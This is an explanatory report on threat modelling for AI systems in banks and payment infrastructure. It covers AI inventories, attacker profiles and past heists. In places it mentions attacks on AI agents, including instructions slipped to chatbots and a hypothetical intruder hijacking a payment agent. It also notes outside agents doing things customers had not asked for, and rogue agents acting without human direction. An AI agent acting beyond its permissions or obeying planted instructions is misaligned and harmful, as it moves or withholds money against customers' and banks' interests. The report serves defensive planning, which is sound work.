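# Threat modelling for AI in financial infrastructure against criminals and states

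## What a threat model is and why the attacker's aim matters

Threat modelling means working out, before any attack, what a system has to protect, who might attack it and how, what harm they could do, and what the system's owners will do about it. The resulting structured account is called a threat model. Engineers at Microsoft were doing this by 1999 to catch flaws while a design was still easy to change, and security teams have since applied it to networks, companies and whole industries.

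Banks and insurers use AI to score transactions for fraud, price risks and answer customers, and some are starting to use AI agents, which can take actions such as releasing a payment. These firms also depend on financial market infrastructures, the shared systems for paying, clearing, settling or recording transactions. Threat models for these systems need to cover at least two sorts of attacker. A financially motivated attacker must turn access into funds that nobody can trace or recall. A state attacker, which may be a government body or a group acting for one, may be after intelligence, leverage, disruption or revenue. Both can exploit the same weakness to enter a bank and then do different things once inside, so a threat model built around one can be badly wrong about the other.

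### The four questions

Shostack (2024), in *Understanding the Four-Question Framework for Threat Modeling*, sets out the questions that organise most modern work in the field:

1. What are we working on?
2. What can go wrong?
3. What are we going to do about it?
4. Did we do a good job?

Adam Shostack, a consultant who spent nearly a decade at Microsoft, arrived at this wording between 2006 and 2014. He prefers "working on" to "building" because it keeps a team focused on what it can still change, while "building" can lead people to reopen finished work. He asks what can go wrong, and avoids the word "threat", so that executives and engineers can both answer without first arguing over definitions. "Do about it" allows four responses: reduce the risk, remove it, accept it, or transfer it, for example by buying insurance. The last question covers whether the work was both effective and efficient.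 The Threat Modeling Manifesto, a statement by a group of practitioners, softens it to "a good enough job". Shostack thinks that version suits beginners but draws attention away from the long run.

A bank's threat model might start with its fraud-scoring model and the payment data that feeds it. A criminal could learn by trial and error which purchases score as harmless. The bank could limit how many attempts each account gets, then check after six months whether fraud of that kind had fallen.

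Practitioners have several aids for working out what can go wrong. STRIDE, which Loren Kohnfelder and Praerit Garg wrote at Microsoft in 1999, is a checklist of six kinds of threat: spoofing (posing as someone else), tampering, repudiation (denying one's own actions), information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege (gaining rights one should not have). An attack tree starts from an unwanted outcome and splits it into the steps that could cause it, so that defenders can see which steps to block. MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, keeps ATT&CK, a public catalogue of what real intruders do before and after they break into a network. According to *Threat Modeling with ATT&CK*, by MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense, the catalogue supplies evidence for the second and third questions. ATLAS is the companion catalogue for attacks on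 AI systems, and the Center (2026) has been writing software that replays some of these attacks, beginning with instructions slipped to company chatbots. The Center also publishes the Fight Fraud Framework (F3), which describes fraudsters' tactics in the same style.

None of this obliges a team to say what the attacker wants. Tampering with a payment record counts as tampering whoever does it. An attack tree comes closest, if its root is a real attacker's goal ("move £5 million out of the bank and keep it") and not just a bad event. Deciding the scope is also difficult. Shostack advises each team to concentrate on its own part of a system, and warns that as analysts take in larger systems, they can act on less of what they find. That is sound advice for a team writing a mobile app, but it is harder to apply in finance, where a single payment crosses several organisations.

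### How a payment moves

Suppose a customer tells her bank to pay £2,000 to a builder who banks elsewhere. Her bank checks that the instruction came from her, that she has the money, and that nothing about the payment looks suspicious. It deducts the sum from her balance and sends an order through a payment system, the shared network banks use to exchange these orders. The builder's bank adds the sum to his balance. Her bank now owes the builder's bank £2,000. Clearing means checking and adding up the debts between banks, and settlement is the transfer that pays them off, usually between accounts the two banks hold at the central bank.

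Some payment systems let debts between banks accumulate and settle the net amount at intervals. A real-time gross settlement system, such as Fedwire in the United States or CHAPS in the United Kingdom, settles each payment individually and immediately. International payments are slower because no single central bank serves both sides. Instead, banks hold accounts with one another and send payment instructions over SWIFT, a messaging network that holds no money.

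Delays in clearing payments make theft harder. In *The Cyber Threat Landscape*, a survey for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a US think tank, Nish and Naumaan (2019) estimated that international transfers take 24 to 48 hours to clear, which is usually long enough for banks to stop a stolen payment. They judged that most heists fail at this stage rather than at the break-in. In July 2016, attackers inside a South Asian bank ordered transfers of $150 million from its own systems, and minutes later the same thing happened at a bank in West Africa. The receiving banks noticed both, and no money was lost. Nish and Naumaan warned that faster payments remove this protection.

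In securities and derivatives markets, a clearing house becomes the buyer to every seller and the seller to every buyer. It collects collateral from its members so that one member's collapse does not ruin the others. A reinsurer insures insurers. An insurer that has sold too many policies against the same hurricane or cyberattack pays a reinsurer to bear part of the loss. Both businesses take on risks from other firms, so false figures at either one can cause losses far beyond it.

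### Three roles for AI

In an attack on financial infrastructure, AI can be the target, the attacker's tool or the defender's tool.

Attackers may target any AI system that a financial firm runs, from a credit model to an agent that pays invoices. Agents are the newest of these targets. In February 2026, MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense published an investigation of OpenClaw, an open-source agent that makes decisions and completes tasks without continuous human oversight. The team mapped attacks on OpenClaw to the ATLAS catalogue and looked for the techniques that attackers could not easily do without, because defending against those is most effective.

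Attackers use AI to write convincing messages, imitate voices and search software for flaws. In *Enduring Cyber Threats and Emerging Challenges to the Financial Sector*, the second Carnegie survey, Nish, Naumaan and Muir (2020) noted that fraudsters had already tried faked audio, and said the concern should extend to every check that relies on a voice, including an ordinary phone call between two people. Frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, have since changed the cost of such attacks. Defenders use AI to detect fraud, sort alerts and find flaws in their own software before attackers do.

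Each role belongs in a different part of the threat model. An AI system that might come under attack belongs under the question "What are we working on?" The attacker's AI changes the estimate of what can go wrong and how often. The defender's AI is a response to those threats, but once a bank relies on a fraud detector, attackers have a reason to target it, so it must also be listed among the things to protect. All three roles are present when a criminal uses AI to compose transactions that evade a bank's fraud model.

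### One access, two aims

A hypothetical case shows why a threat model should include the attacker's aim as a separate item. A mid-sized bank has an AI agent that reads every outgoing business payment, compares it with the customer's history and the attached invoice, and releases it or holds it for a clerk. An intruder finds a way to control the agent's decision on any payment.

If the intruder is a thief, he needs only a few approvals. On a Friday evening, he sends payments of ordinary size from a hijacked customer account to accounts that accomplices have opened for him. He wants everything else at the bank to run normally, because the bank will start recalling funds if it notices trouble. He will probably lose his access once he uses it. He fails if the receiving banks freeze the money before he can withdraw it, no matter how completely he controlled the agent.

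A hostile state may not steal any money. Its officers might spend a year reading which firms pay which suppliers, which is useful intelligence in itself. Then, in the week of a diplomatic crisis, they could make the agent hold every payment, including wages, or release so many wrong payments that the bank can no longer vouch for its records. They don't need accomplices or money laundering, and they may want everyone to notice the attack.

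The two cases call for different defences. A one-day delay on payments to new recipients hurts the thief badly but does nothing to a state that wants payments to stop. A rule that holds all payments whenever the agent behaves oddly would even help the state by stopping them. Against the state, the bank needs clerks who can release large numbers of payments by hand and a clean copy of its records that the intruder cannot reach. A bank that planned only for the thief would struggle to justify the expense.

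The aims and methods of states and criminals can overlap. Some states, such as North Korea, direct thieves to raise revenue, and these groups need to get the money out just as any criminal does. Thieves may also cause damage, as in May 2018, when attackers took $10 million from Banco de Chile through international transfers while malware wiped several thousand of the bank's machines and halted its operations for days. Nish and Naumaan read the destruction as a smokescreen for the theft, so anyone who inferred the aim from the damage would have got it wrong. They add that people who have learned a bank's core systems in order to rob it could use the same knowledge to cripple it.

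One attacker can also pass its access to another. Nish and colleagues describe infections in 2018 where TA505, a Russian-speaking criminal group, gave its access to victims' networks to Lazarus, a North Korean group. They thought TA505 had most likely sold it. A bank whose network was passed on this way could correctly identify the first intruder and still prepare for the wrong attack.

### How threat modelling came to finance

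Financial regulators were early to insist on tests that imitate real attackers. In 2014 the Bank of England launched CBEST, a scheme in which testers use intelligence about actual attack groups to simulate an attack on a firm. In 2020 Nish and colleagues listed similar schemes in Hong Kong, the European Union, Singapore, Saudi Arabia and Malaysia.

The most systematic attempt at a threat model for the sector began in 2018, when the US Department of Homeland Security commissioned MITRE to develop a set of models ranging from a single institution to the whole financial system (MITRE, *Identifying and Mitigating Cyber Threats to Financial Systems*). Bodeau, McCollum and Fox (2018) surveyed existing frameworks in *Cyber Threat Modeling*, the first product of that work, and concluded that none was sufficient for the programme. STRIDE, for example, sorts attacks into types but does not cover specific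 methods. The handbook used by US bank examiners described attackers as differing in capability and motive but left out nation states.

Their own framework matches attackers' goals with the actors who typically hold them and the targets they typically choose, so the aim helps to predict the target. It links fraud and theft to insiders and criminals, who target customer databases and the services that control who may log in. It links undermining public confidence or causing instability to activists and to professional criminals aligned with a state, who target networks, public-facing services and the transaction data itself. But the detailed version excludes state-sponsored military groups, on the grounds that governments must deal with them. That is reasonable if the purpose is to tell a bank what to buy, but it leaves the model with a row for geopolitical goals and without some of the actors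 most likely to pursue them.

Fox, Arnoth and colleagues, in *Enhanced Cyber Threat Model for Financial Services Sector Institutions*, added detailed attack methods from ATT&CK and other catalogues to the framework. Bodeau and McCollum (2018), in *System-of-Systems Threat Model*, extended it from single firms to networks of firms, such as card processing. By then the project had covered 21 models and frameworks and interviewed executives at 11 large institutions. Bodeau and McCollum noticed that the sector's big joint exercises rehearsed responding to a disruption without profiling whoever caused it. Their own scenarios profile the attacker and allow for several at once. A state might direct criminal groups closely, or leave malware and a list of targets for criminals to find and use in their own interest.

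In the 2019 Carnegie survey, Nish and Naumaan traced attackers' move from stolen card numbers in the late 1990s to online banking customers, then to banks' own payment systems from about 2014, and to the networks between banks by 2018. In the next year's survey, Nish and colleagues grouped attackers by motive. They expected these groups to last because motives come from outside computing and change far more slowly than techniques.

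One detailed case suggests that practice inside banks has been patchier. In *Cyber Threat Modeling for Protecting the Crown Jewels*, Alevizos and Stavrou (2022) followed a real bank as it modelled threats to a payments application on its mainframe. The bank used IRAM2, a risk method from the Information Security Forum that supplies a standard list of 32 threats. In workshops, staff removed nation states, organised crime and every other outside attacker from the list. They reasoned that the mainframe had no connection to the internet, and that an outsider who got in by tricking an employee would then look like an employee, a threat they had already counted. Alevizos and Stavrou call this a great loophole. A skilled group with a foothold would attack differently from a disgruntled clerk, and the bank had rated ordinary employees as unlikely attackers because it trusted them.

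This case covers one bank and one method, and the staff themselves cut states from the list they started with. It is thin support for general conclusions about threat modelling in finance, although Alevizos and Stavrou's wider review also found that most methods lack a catalogue of threats and that the available catalogues are too generic for banks. The case does show how reasonable the mistake looked to the staff. IRAM2 has a place to record each attacker's motivation, but the staff had removed states before anyone filled it in, and the bank's attack tree set out how the system could be attacked without specifying an attacker. Alevizos and Stavrou would add a category for employees who unwittingly let an intruder in, and use ATT&CK to trace the intruder's movement from there. That fixes the analysis of the intruder's route, but the team would still have to ask what a state would want with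 the payments application once it got there.

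## Listing the AI systems, what they can do and what they depend on

To answer Shostack's first question, "What are we working on?", a firm needs an inventory of every AI system whose failure or capture could hurt the firm, with enough detail to judge how. A security team cannot tell from an entry reading "fraud model, version 4" whether the model can stop a payment by itself or whose computers it runs on.

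### Drawing up the inventory

A bank can start from records it already keeps: its register of models, its software contracts, its cloud bills, and the list of accounts that programs use to log in to other programs. Each record catches systems that the others miss. In the United States, a model register kept to follow regulators' guidance on model risk could omit the bank's newest and most active systems. US regulators replaced that guidance in April 2026, and the new version leaves out generative AI (systems that produce text, code or images) and AI agents, according to Rodríguez Fernández (2026) in *Artificial Intelligence and Financial Stability*, a study for the Spanish research foundation Funcas.

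The second step is to work backwards from services that customers would miss within a day. For wages, for example, the team follows a payment from the employer's instruction to its settlement in the employee's account and asks staff at each stage which software scores, sorts or decides anything. This often turns up systems that nobody thought of as AI.

For each system, the team then records five things. The entry for the hypothetical payment agent in the previous section might look like this:

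| What to record | The payment agent |
|---|---|
| Inputs | The payment order, the customer's payment history, and the invoice, which an outsider wrote |
| Outputs | A decision to release or hold, with a reason for the clerk |
| Actions it can take without a person | Release payments up to £50,000; hold any payment |
| Actions that nobody can reliably undo | Release through a real-time system; a hold that runs past a deadline |
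| Suppliers | The company that makes the language model, the cloud company that runs it, and the seller of the invoice-reading software |

Under inputs, the team should note who can write to each one, because an attacker who can do so may be able to influence the system without breaking in. Under outputs, it should note where each one goes next, since one model's score is often another model's input. The team should fill in the third row from the permissions on the agent's account, because the design document describes only what the builders meant the agent to do.

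### Actions that cannot be undone

An action is reversible if the bank can restore the earlier position by itself before the harm occurs. Wrongly blocking a card is reversible, because a clerk can unblock it in a minute. Releasing a payment through a real-time system is not, because the bank can recover the money only if the other bank agrees and the money is still there. Leaking data, such as a customer list, cannot be reversed at all, because nobody can make the recipient forget it.

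The harm from wrong decisions depends on how many there are and how quickly they are reversed. A hold on one supplier's payment is a nuisance, but if a company's wages are held overnight, employees may miss their rent, and releasing the money the next morning does not repair that. Staff who could reverse ten wrong decisions by hand could need weeks to reverse 200,000. The inventory should therefore record how many actions a system can take in an hour and how many of them staff can undo in that time.

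A state may want only to hold payments or read them. The list should therefore record which systems can hold payments as carefully as which can release them, and a system should never be left off because it takes no actions.

### How widely firms use AI, and how much it does alone

The most detailed recent count comes from the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), a survey run jointly with the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how UK financial firms behave. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reports that 196 firms responded and 86% of them used AI, compared with 75% in 2024 and 58% in 2022. The regulators warn that the mix of firms and the scope changed between surveys, which limits the comparison. Use is very uneven. *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms* (Wraight, 2026)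 reports that the ten heaviest users accounted for 43% of all systems, while almost half the firms had ten or fewer. A small firm may therefore be able to list its systems in an afternoon.

More than 85% of the large euro-area banks under European supervision use AI in some form, Pedro Machado of the European Central Bank's (ECB's) Supervisory Board said in a February speech (Machado, 2026, *Technology is neutral, governance is not*).

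DIGIT reports that 80% of the 105 UK firms that completed the full survey had deployed agents. Only 2% had agents with broad autonomy, the figure press coverage has emphasised, but 46% had agents that execute actions within predefined rules. The payment agent in the table would belong in that larger group, even though it can send £50,000 out of the bank before anyone checks the payment. More reassuringly, no more than 9% of firms used agents, or planned to within a year, for any one sensitive task such as executing trades, initiating payments or approving outcomes for customers. That figure excludes older systems such as fraud models, which have been declining card payments without human review for many years.

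### The main uses, one by one

A fraud detection model takes in the amount, the time, the device, the recipient and the customer's past behaviour, and produces a probability that the payment is fraudulent. The bank then applies a rule. Suppose it blocks a payment when the expected loss from letting it through exceeds the expected cost of annoying an honest customer:

p × L > (1 − p) × c

Here p is the model's probability of fraud, L is the amount at risk and c is the cost of a wrongful block. With c set at £5, the bank blocks a £400 payment if p is above about 1.2%. If someone changes c to £50 in a settings file, the cut-off rises to about 11%, although the model has not changed. So the inventory should list the settings as well as the model, and name the people who can edit those settings.

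*AI's impact on banking* (Singh, Schupbach and colleagues, 2025) describes how 13 banks build these models, based on workshops that European supervisors held with them. The banks mostly used models based on decision trees, which split cases by a series of yes-or-no questions, and used neural networks mainly to detect fraud. They generally developed the models themselves but often ran them on outside clouds. None let a model keep learning after deployment. If that is typical, a model's behaviour changes only when staff retrain or replace it, so the inventory should record the training data and who approves a new version. Singh and colleagues caution against generalising from so few banks.

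Banks run two checks against illicit money. Sanctions screening compares the names on a payment with official lists and holds the payment if it finds a possible match. Money-laundering monitoring usually looks for suspicious patterns across many payments after they have gone through, and sends alerts to investigators. It rarely blocks anything, but a missed alert effectively lets the money keep moving, and it may have crossed several borders by the time anyone notices. Both checks rely on outside data, such as sanctions lists and company ownership records, and the suppliers of that data belong in the entry.

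AI credit scoring models use the application, account history and credit bureau records to estimate how likely a borrower is to default. Banks run them alongside traditional models, as the ECB (2025) noted in an annex to the workshop findings. Many lenders approve small loans automatically. A lender can easily correct a wrong refusal if the applicant complains, but it usually can't recover a loan paid out to a false identity.

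A trading firm's list of AI systems depends on what it counts as AI. JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater do not let AI decide trades by itself, according to 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese report that draws on the Financial Times. Yet Rodríguez Fernández cites International Monetary Fund figures from 2024 that attribute about 70% of US share trading to algorithms, and a Dutch regulator's finding that trading firms use machine learning in 80 to 100% of their algorithms. Both can be true if "AI" means a system that chooses what to buy and "algorithm" means a program that splits a large order into small ones or adjusts a quoted price. The inventory should include both, because a program that sends orders in milliseconds also acts without a person. Exchanges cancel some obvious errors, but the firm can reverse other trades only by trading back at the new price.

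Clearing houses use margin models to decide how much collateral each member must post. A common rule is that the collateral should cover the loss on a member's positions in at least 99% of cases over the time it would take to sell them. For a £200 million position whose value typically moves 1% a day, with two days to sell and normally distributed price changes, the sum is

2.33 × 1% × √2 × £200 million ≈ £6.6 million.

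If the estimate of daily movement doubles, the demand doubles too, and the member must find another £6.6 million, often within hours. An estimate that is too low leaves the clearing house short of collateral if the member fails. If the estimate is too high, members lose cash they may need, and although the clearing house can return the cash later, it cannot easily restore a member that it has declared in default for not paying. Banks use liquidity models in a similar way, to forecast how much cash they will need during the day to settle their payments. Many models of both kinds are ordinary statistics and fall outside strict definitions of AI. They still belong on the list if an AI system supplies their inputs or staff follow their output without checking it.

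In the UK survey, only 16% of firms used agents for automated customer communications, while 34% either used them or planned to. A customer service agent might look up balances, explain charges, or change a phone number. Changing a phone number deserves its own line in the inventory because the bank will send its security codes to the new number until staff change it back.

Coding agents, which write and alter software, are the most widely deployed type in the UK survey, along with office productivity agents. Operations and IT accounted for about 31% of all reported AI systems, up from around 22% in 2024, and Wraight adds that no other area exceeded 11%. Machado describes the same shift in the euro area, where banks use generative AI for coding, system maintenance and incident handling. Some of this work requires access to production systems, the live systems that hold balances and move money.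 A coding agent with that access may be able to delete records or change the payment software. A firm could therefore truthfully report that none of its agents initiates payments, even though one of them can rewrite the software that does.

Insurers use AI to set premiums and handle claims. A pricing model might use the applicant's history, the location of a building and the output of a catastrophe model, which simulates thousands of possible storms or earthquakes. Most insurers buy catastrophe models from a handful of specialist vendors. A claims model might estimate repair costs from photographs and pay small claims automatically, and these payments are hard to recover. If a pricing model underprices 10,000 policies before anyone notices, the insurer usually has to honour all of them for a year.

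### Dependence on a few suppliers

UK firms increasingly use AI built by outside suppliers, who provided 17% of reported AI systems in 2022, 33% in 2024 and 39% in 2026. Among systems that firms rated as highly material, Wraight reports that the share rose from 35% to 53% in two years.

Cloud computing is the most concentrated part of the chain. In the previous survey, the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), the three largest providers accounted for 73% of reported cloud providers. In 2026, the three largest accounted for 79% of cloud and computing relationships.

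The most widely cited figure for the models themselves is that the top three providers supply 44% of the third-party models UK firms use. It comes from the 2024 survey, up from 18% in 2022, though Rodríguez Fernández still gave it as the current figure in June 2026. The best current evidence is a global survey, the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026), which found that 76% of financial firms used models from OpenAI, 57% from Google, 35% from Anthropic and 15% from the Chinese company DeepSeek. About 63% had built internal workflows on such general-purpose outside models.

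These numbers can't be compared with the 44% to show a trend, because the UK figure is a share of supply relationships, while the Cambridge figures count firms, and a firm that uses two suppliers appears under both. The Cambridge figures also don't measure how much a firm depends on a supplier. One bank may use OpenAI's models to tidy up memos and another to decide which payments to release, and both would count towards the 76%. A bank can work out how much it depends on each supplier by listing which systems would stop working if that supplier's service stopped, and how long staff could manage without them.

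Regulators have approached the problem mainly by focusing on cloud providers. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, named dependence on outside suppliers as one of four AI-related vulnerabilities in 2024. The Bank of England's policy committee said in the *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published in November, that common technologies and providers were deepening the connections between firms. The UK Treasury has designated the UK or European arms of Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle as critical third parties, which allows regulators to directly oversee the services they provide to the financial sector. It has not designated OpenAI or Anthropic. In any case, as Wraight notes, financial firms remain responsible for their own checks and contingency plans.

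### Agents that belong to the customers

So far the inventory covers systems that the bank built, bought or rented. In October 2026, Axios reported that major US banks were detecting outside AI agents at work in customers' accounts (Mills, 2026, *Scoop*). Usually the customer had given an agent a username and password and asked it to do something, which breaks most banks' rules. Some agents had telephoned call centres or appeared to do things the customer had not asked for. Banks often could not tell whether a customer was directing an agent, and one executive said they also struggled to tell one agent from another.

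According to Mills's unnamed sources, Morgan Stanley had begun blocking outside agents, while JPMorgan, Bank of America and Citi were restricting them. Morgan Stanley said it had not observed "rogue AI agents accessing our platforms", but that denial may not cover agents that use a password with its owner's consent.

A search of the bank's own records would not have found these agents, because the bank has no contract with their makers, does not pay for them and has issued them no account. In its logs, an agent's visit looks like the customer logging in. Yet the agent can do anything the customer can, and if thousands of customers use the same one, the bank depends on a supplier it has never dealt with. The bank's fraud model may also become less accurate if it learned normal behaviour from people, who type slowly and hesitate.

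The team can fix this by adding entry points to the list. For online banking, the mobile app and the call centre, it records what a user who has passed the login checks can do, and assumes that the user may be software. It can then decide which actions, such as adding a new payee, need a fresh check that an agent could not complete alone. Mills reports that most banks have authorised read-only access for agents or are moving towards it, following the model they already use for budgeting apps. Read-only access would prevent an agent from moving money, but would do little to stop a state from finding out whom an official pays.

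### How inventories fail

The risk often comes from the suppliers' own suppliers. For example, a bank buys a claims-handling service from a small software company, which sends the text to a model company, which rents its computers from a cloud company. The bank's records show only the software company. Buying from several suppliers may not reduce the risk, because model and cloud companies are tied to each other. Rodríguez Fernández points to Microsoft's $13 billion stake in OpenAI and Amazon's computing commitments to Anthropic. EU law requires banks to keep a clear view of subcontracting risks wherever a service supports a critical function, but a bank doesn't gain that knowledge just by putting a clause in a contract. In the UK survey, 24% of firms claimed deep knowledge of the AI systems they bought, against 77% for those they had built, and 81% relied on assurances from the vendor. A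 bank can ask each supplier to name the companies whose failure would stop its service within a day, and to give notice before changing any of them.

Banks also acquire AI through routine software updates. A vendor can add an assistant to a document system or a case-management tool without anyone at the bank choosing it or a purchasing committee reviewing it. An inventory of AI systems can therefore be out of date within two months. In the UK survey, 94% of firms had firm-wide policies or standards for AI, but only around half reported continuous monitoring or periodic reviews of the systems themselves. Someone has to be responsible for reading release notes, and the bank should be able to keep new AI features switched off until that person has looked at them.

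The last common failure is to list what a system does and overlook what else it is able to do. An agent that matches invoices to orders may run under a clerk's old account, which can also change suppliers' bank details. Nobody remembers that permission because the agent has never used it, but an intruder who controls the agent could use it. The team can compare the permissions each account holds with those it has used over the past three months and remove the unused ones, except those needed for jobs that run only at year end. It should also check what agents can do in combination. If one agent can edit the supplier list and another pays whoever is on it, an intruder who controls the first can redirect payments without controlling the second.

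## Describing the attackers

Once a bank has listed its AI systems, it needs to work out what an intruder would do with them, which depends on who the intruder is. The usual labels ("activist", "organised crime", "nation state") are too coarse. "Nation state" covers both an intelligence service that reads payment records for ten years and a military unit that empties an account in one night. A more useful description is a profile that lists a few attributes, each of which affects what the attacker does after getting in or which defences work.

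### What to record about an attacker

Seven attributes cover most of what a bank needs to know. The team should fill them in for a single operation, meaning one attempt by one group for one purpose, because a group may rob a bank one month and spy on an arms maker the next. Typical entries look like this:

| Attribute | Financially motivated attacker | State attacker after intelligence, leverage or disruption |
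|---|---|---|
| Aim | Money, or data to sell or use for extortion | Knowing who pays whom, gaining a hold over another country, or stopping its payments |
| Budget | The proceeds of earlier crimes; each operation should make a profit | Public money; no need for profit |
| Patience | Weeks or months, since waiting earns nothing and risks discovery | Months or years |
| Access to insiders and suppliers | Bribes, threats, and access bought from other criminals | The same, plus trained agents, intercepted communications and legal power over companies at home |
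| Need for cash-out | Total: without it the attack has failed | None |
| Fear of exposure | Arrest, and the loss of the money | Retaliation, sanctions and loss of access, though some states want an audience |
| Stake in the financial system's survival | High: thieves need working banks to move and spend money | Depends on the country's trade, reserves and existing sanctions |

*A Mythos moment?* (Aldasoro, Auer and colleagues, 2026), a bulletin from the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, adds two types of attacker, individuals who act for profit, notoriety or ideology and firms that spy on competitors. The same seven rows can describe them. An activist, for instance, has a small budget, doesn't need to cash out and usually wants publicity. The bulletin also describes a black market in undisclosed software flaws, stolen passwords and ready-made tools, where attackers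 can buy abilities they lack.

Attackers differ most in whether they need to cash out. Those who do rely on people outside the bank to open accounts, swap currencies and carry cash, and any of these people may talk to the police or disappear with the money.

The team's description of an attacker's fear of exposure should cover when exposure would hurt the attacker as well as how much. A thief needs secrecy until the money is out of reach, which may take only hours, while a spy needs it for as long as the information stays useful. A saboteur may welcome attention and still deny responsibility. Better monitoring might persuade the spy to withdraw but would not deter the saboteur.

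The last row can also differ between two hostile states. A country whose companies earn dollars and whose central bank holds foreign bonds would hurt itself by stopping dollar payments, although it could still read them. Sanctions have already cut North Korea and Iran off from most of the dollar payment system, so these two states have less to lose if it stops. But North Korea still needs cryptocurrency exchanges and traders to keep operating, because it uses them to turn stolen coins into spendable money.

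Criminals can recruit insiders too, though teams often assume that only states can. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a study of how AI developers can protect their secrets, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked security experts how feasible various attacks were for attackers of different abilities. The experts rated methods that work through people, such as bribery, as highly feasible at every level, including the lowest. They were considering attacks on AI companies, but a local gang could also bribe a bank clerk who is in debt. States have the advantage in slower methods, such as getting someone hired and waiting for them to be promoted.

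Harmful acts that AI agents commit without human direction fit neither column. *Banks batten down the hatches for rogue AI agent swarms* (Crosman, 2026) reports that banks were already preparing for rogue agents in September. The team should record these acts against the systems in the inventory, as ways those systems can fail, because there is no attacker to profile: such an agent has no one paying it, no accomplices and no fear of arrest.

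### Capability apart from motive

Budget, patience and access make up much of an attacker's capability, which teams easily confuse with motive. They expect a state's attack to be sophisticated and take a crude one for the work of criminals. RAND, a US research organisation, published a scale in 2024 that helps keep the two apart. It comes from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a report on protecting trained AI models from theft, and sorts operations into five levels of "operational capacity" (OC):

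| Level | People | Time | Budget for the operation | Typical attackers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One, with limited expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 | Hobbyists; experienced hackers attacking at random |
| OC2 | One, broadly capable | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Individual professionals; capable groups with a low-priority target |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | Up to $1 million | Well-known criminal groups, industrial spies, well-funded terrorists; also insiders |
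| OC4 | 100, from several professions | A year | Up to $10 million | Leading state-sponsored groups and many intelligence agencies |
| OC5 | 1,000, years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | The most capable states, for their few top priorities |

Each level includes the abilities of those below it. At the top two levels, attackers can also use state resources such as legal cover and the interception of communications. RAND estimates that the leading cyber powers can each mount more than 100 OC4 operations a year, but only a handful at OC5.

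The definitions do not mention motive. If a state hires one competent hacker for three weeks, the operation belongs at OC2. RAND put disgruntled employees at OC3 alongside crime syndicates because a robust defence against either takes a similar investment, although the measures only partly overlap. A bank that wants protection at OC3 therefore has to plan for both kinds of attacker.

Two further points affect how a bank should use the scale. States reuse their tools. Suppose a secret way into a common web browser costs $500,000. A gang that uses it once must recover the whole sum from one robbery, while a state that uses it on 50 targets spends $10,000 on each. For this reason RAND warns against judging what a state might do from the full cost of an attack. The number of attempts matters too, because RAND's experts estimated the chance that a single operation would succeed. If each attempt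 has a 2% chance and attackers make 100 independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 87%.

The experts agreed much more about the lower three levels than about OC4 and OC5, so estimates of what the strongest states can do are less certain. The scale also omits some skills needed to steal money. A thief can use a copied AI model straight away but has to launder stolen money, and RAND had no reason to count launderers or people who understand payment software. Ten professionals with $1 million might get into a bank easily and still keep none of the money, so besides the attacker's level, the team has to record whether the attacker needs to cash out and has the means to do so. Headcount will also become a less reliable measure if AI lets one attacker do the work of several.

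### Robbing banks and exchanges for a state

In February 2016, attackers stole $81 million from Bangladesh's central bank. They were trying to steal $1 billion, according to Courthouse News. The U.S. Department of Justice's *North Korean Regime-Backed Programmer Charged With Conspiracy to Conduct Multiple Cyber Attacks*, which announced a criminal complaint in 2018, describes how they did it. The attackers used deceptive emails to get into the bank's network, then reached the terminals that connected the bank to the SWIFT messaging network. From there they sent messages that appeared genuine, instructing the Federal Reserve Bank of New York to move Bangladesh's money to accounts elsewhere in Asia.

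The break-in took rare skill. Nish and Naumaan describe how the attackers worked out how the SWIFT software was designed and altered it while it was running to get past its security features. They also tried to hide the evidence. A good intelligence service has these abilities, but the operation still depended on getting the money out, as any theft does.

US prosecutors attribute the theft to the Lazarus Group, a hacking team that they say the North Korean government sponsors. Their complaint charged one member, Park Jin Hyok, who they say worked for a government front company. They also blame the group for wrecking thousands of computers at Sony Pictures in 2014, in revenge for a film, and for WannaCry, a program that locked hundreds of thousands of computers in 2017. Investigators connected the attacks through shared email accounts, false names, code and internet addresses. These remain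 allegations, but if they are right, the same group stole money in one operation and sabotaged computers in another, so a profile should describe the operation rather than the group.

A later indictment accused Park and two other men of belonging to units of North Korea's military intelligence agency. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *3 North Korean Military Hackers Indicted in Wide-Ranging Scheme to Commit Cyber-attacks*, the group tried to steal more than $1.2 billion from banks between 2015 and 2019, in countries including Vietnam, Mexico and Malta. It needed ordinary criminals to collect the proceeds. Ghaleb Alaumary, a Canadian-American, organised crews in the United States and Canada to launder millions of dollars from the group's cash machine thefts. He did the same work for email fraudsters with no known link to North Korea.

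In the second case, which involved much more money, attackers took roughly $1.5 billion in virtual assets from Bybit, a cryptocurrency exchange, on or about 21 February 2025. Less than a week later, the FBI's *North Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack* (2025) attributed the theft to North Korea. By then the thieves had converted some of the stolen assets into bitcoin and other assets and spread them over thousands of addresses. The FBI published some of these addresses and asked exchanges to block funds from them.

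The thieves kept moving the funds even though anyone could watch on the public blockchain, the shared ledger that records cryptocurrency transfers. This kind of attacker seems to worry very little about exposure, but does worry about having the funds frozen, which explains the hurry. A criminal living in a country that extradites suspects would fear both.

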